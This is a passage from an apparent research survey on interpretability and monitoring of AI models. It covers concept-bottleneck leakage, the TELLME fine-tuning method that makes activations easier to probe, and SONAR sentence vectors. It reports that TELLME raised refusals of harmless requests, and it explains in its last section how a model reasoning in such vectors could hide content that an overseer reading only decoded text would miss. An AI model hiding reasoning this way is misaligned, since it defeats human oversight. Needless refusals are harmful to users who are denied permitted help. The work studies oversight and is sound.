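The first two rows show how misleading the units' names can be. The task was to recognize an object's shape, and the listed concepts reveal little about shape. The ordinary concept bottleneck was still almost perfectly accurate, so units named after other things must have carried most of the information it needed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even the strongest penalty removed very little of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts by hand could make an ordinary concept bottleneck less accurate, because changing a unit also changes any other information it carries.

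The problem is harder for language models than for these image models because no list of concepts covers everything a text might need. Developers can accept leakage, lose accuracy, or add a channel for whatever the listed concepts miss. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing such a channel can make a model much less accurate. Keeping it, however, lets information bypass the named units. Steerling-8B has two such channels, its unnamed concepts and its residual.

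Early in training, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's concept estimates with the true labels at every step, because true labels cannot contain leaked information. They did this less often later, so the model could still benefit from some leakage. They also penalized correlation between the named part and the unnamed part, or side channel. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach that trains the side channel adversarially to contain no information about the named concepts. Both approaches make the named part easier to interpret, but neither makes the side channel readable. If they work, the side channel holds exactly what the concept list omits, so an overseer would have to look there for an unexpected goal.

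A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for one design, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck. The design scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

A more direct test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples and retrain the model. The labels then carry no information about the answer, so if the retrained model still does well, it must be using something else. With such tests, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found no sign of leakage in its own design but strong leakage in an older one, whose final layer reads class information from continuous concept activations. The text classifiers of Sun and colleagues also pass continuous activations to their final layer, so they probably have the same weakness.

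### Training a model to keep behaviours apart

Developers can also make activations easier to read without naming individual units. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond External Monitors*, present a method called TELLME, which fine-tunes a model so that examples of the same behaviour have similar activations and examples of different behaviours do not. At a layer 80% of the way through the model, they take the activation at the last token and scale it to length 1. For an example z and another example z⁺ of the same behaviour, the loss is

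−log [exp(z · z⁺/σ) / Σₖ exp(z · zₖ/σ)],

where the sum runs over one example of each behaviour in the batch, including z⁺, and σ controls how strongly training separates them. The loss falls when z moves closer to z⁺ and away from the others. Further terms keep the model's outputs, and its activations on ordinary conversations, close to those of the original model.

The researchers tested TELLME on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to tell safe answers from harmful ones, identify the type of risk and detect misaligned behaviour. Linear probes became 5.6 percentage points more accurate on average. A simpler monitor, which assigns each activation to the behaviour whose average activation is most similar, gained about 15 points. The simpler monitor benefits more because it compares whole activations, as a nearest-neighbour method does.

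The effective rank of the activations fell from 102 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B, and by a larger proportion in the other two models. This is better evidence that compression and readability are linked than most comparisons between layers, because the layer stays the same. But TELLME also moves the behaviours apart, and in Llama the angle between them grew from 30 to 74 degrees. The experiment therefore shows only that compression helps when labels determine what to compress and what to separate, not that lower rank alone would have helped.

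The terms that preserve the original model matter most when the separated behaviours overlap with its general abilities. When the researchers separated examples involving knowledge, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 84.5% to 82.0% with those terms and to zero without them. The terms made much less difference for safety examples.

TELLME can also change the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. In a version without the constraint on outputs, Llama's rate of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 83.1% to 95.5%, although training never indicated which behaviour was better. Llama also refused 18.0% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 6.4%. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 1.3 points in Llama and 2.0 in Mistral, and rose by 0.4 in Qwen.

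For hidden goals, the method depends on accurate labels. The loss pulls together the activations of all examples labelled "safe", so if some of them are deceptive answers that nobody recognized, training makes their activations more like those of honest answers. The reported gains also come from tests on the same kinds of data used in training, where ordinary probes already do well.

### A sentence in a single vector

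Some translation models have a much tighter bottleneck than any of these language models. SONAR, from Meta, uses a 24-layer encoder to produce a vector of 1,024 numbers for each token of a text. It then pools these into one vector of the same size. A 24-layer decoder writes the translation from this vector and a marker for the target language. The decoder has no other access to the original text.

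Much about a sentence can be read from its vector. In informal experiments with about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations, decoding an English sentence's vector back into English generally reproduced the sentence word for word. A sentence and its translation had similar vectors, but the small difference between them was nearly the same for every pair, so the vector records the source language too. The vector also reflects word order. When the experimenters moved the word "dog" through a row of filler symbols, the vector moved along a smooth arc, and the decoder usually put the word in the right place in sequences of up to about 30 tokens.

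Arithmetic on the vectors could also edit individual words. Subtracting the vector for a sequence containing "dog" from the vector for the same sequence with "cat", then adding the result to a sentence's vector, turned every "dog" in that sentence into "cat". When both sequences also began with an unchanged "dog", only the later "dog" in the sentence changed. These regularities suggest that linear probes could detect some properties of the text, although the experimenters looked at differences between vectors and did not train probes for intent.

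If a model reasoned in such vectors, one per sentence, an overseer could use the decoder to turn each step into text. This decoder is part of the system from the start, whereas a natural-language autoencoder has to learn how to describe activations. But the text would not be a complete record, because the decoder can produce normal-looking text from a vector with unusual content. Shifting an English sentence's vector towards the Spanish ones did not change the decoded text. When the experimenters tried to put a noun where the sentence needed a verb, the decoder wrote a different word that made the sentence grammatical.

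Even this bottleneck has plenty of room for hidden content. At about 4 bits per token, a 30-token sentence contains about 120 bits. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits, so the sentence would need less than 1% of the capacity. SONAR is trained only to represent text, and nothing suggests that its vectors contain hidden content. But a model that used such vectors for reasoning could store information in variations that the decoder ignores, and an overseer who read only the decoded sentences would miss it.
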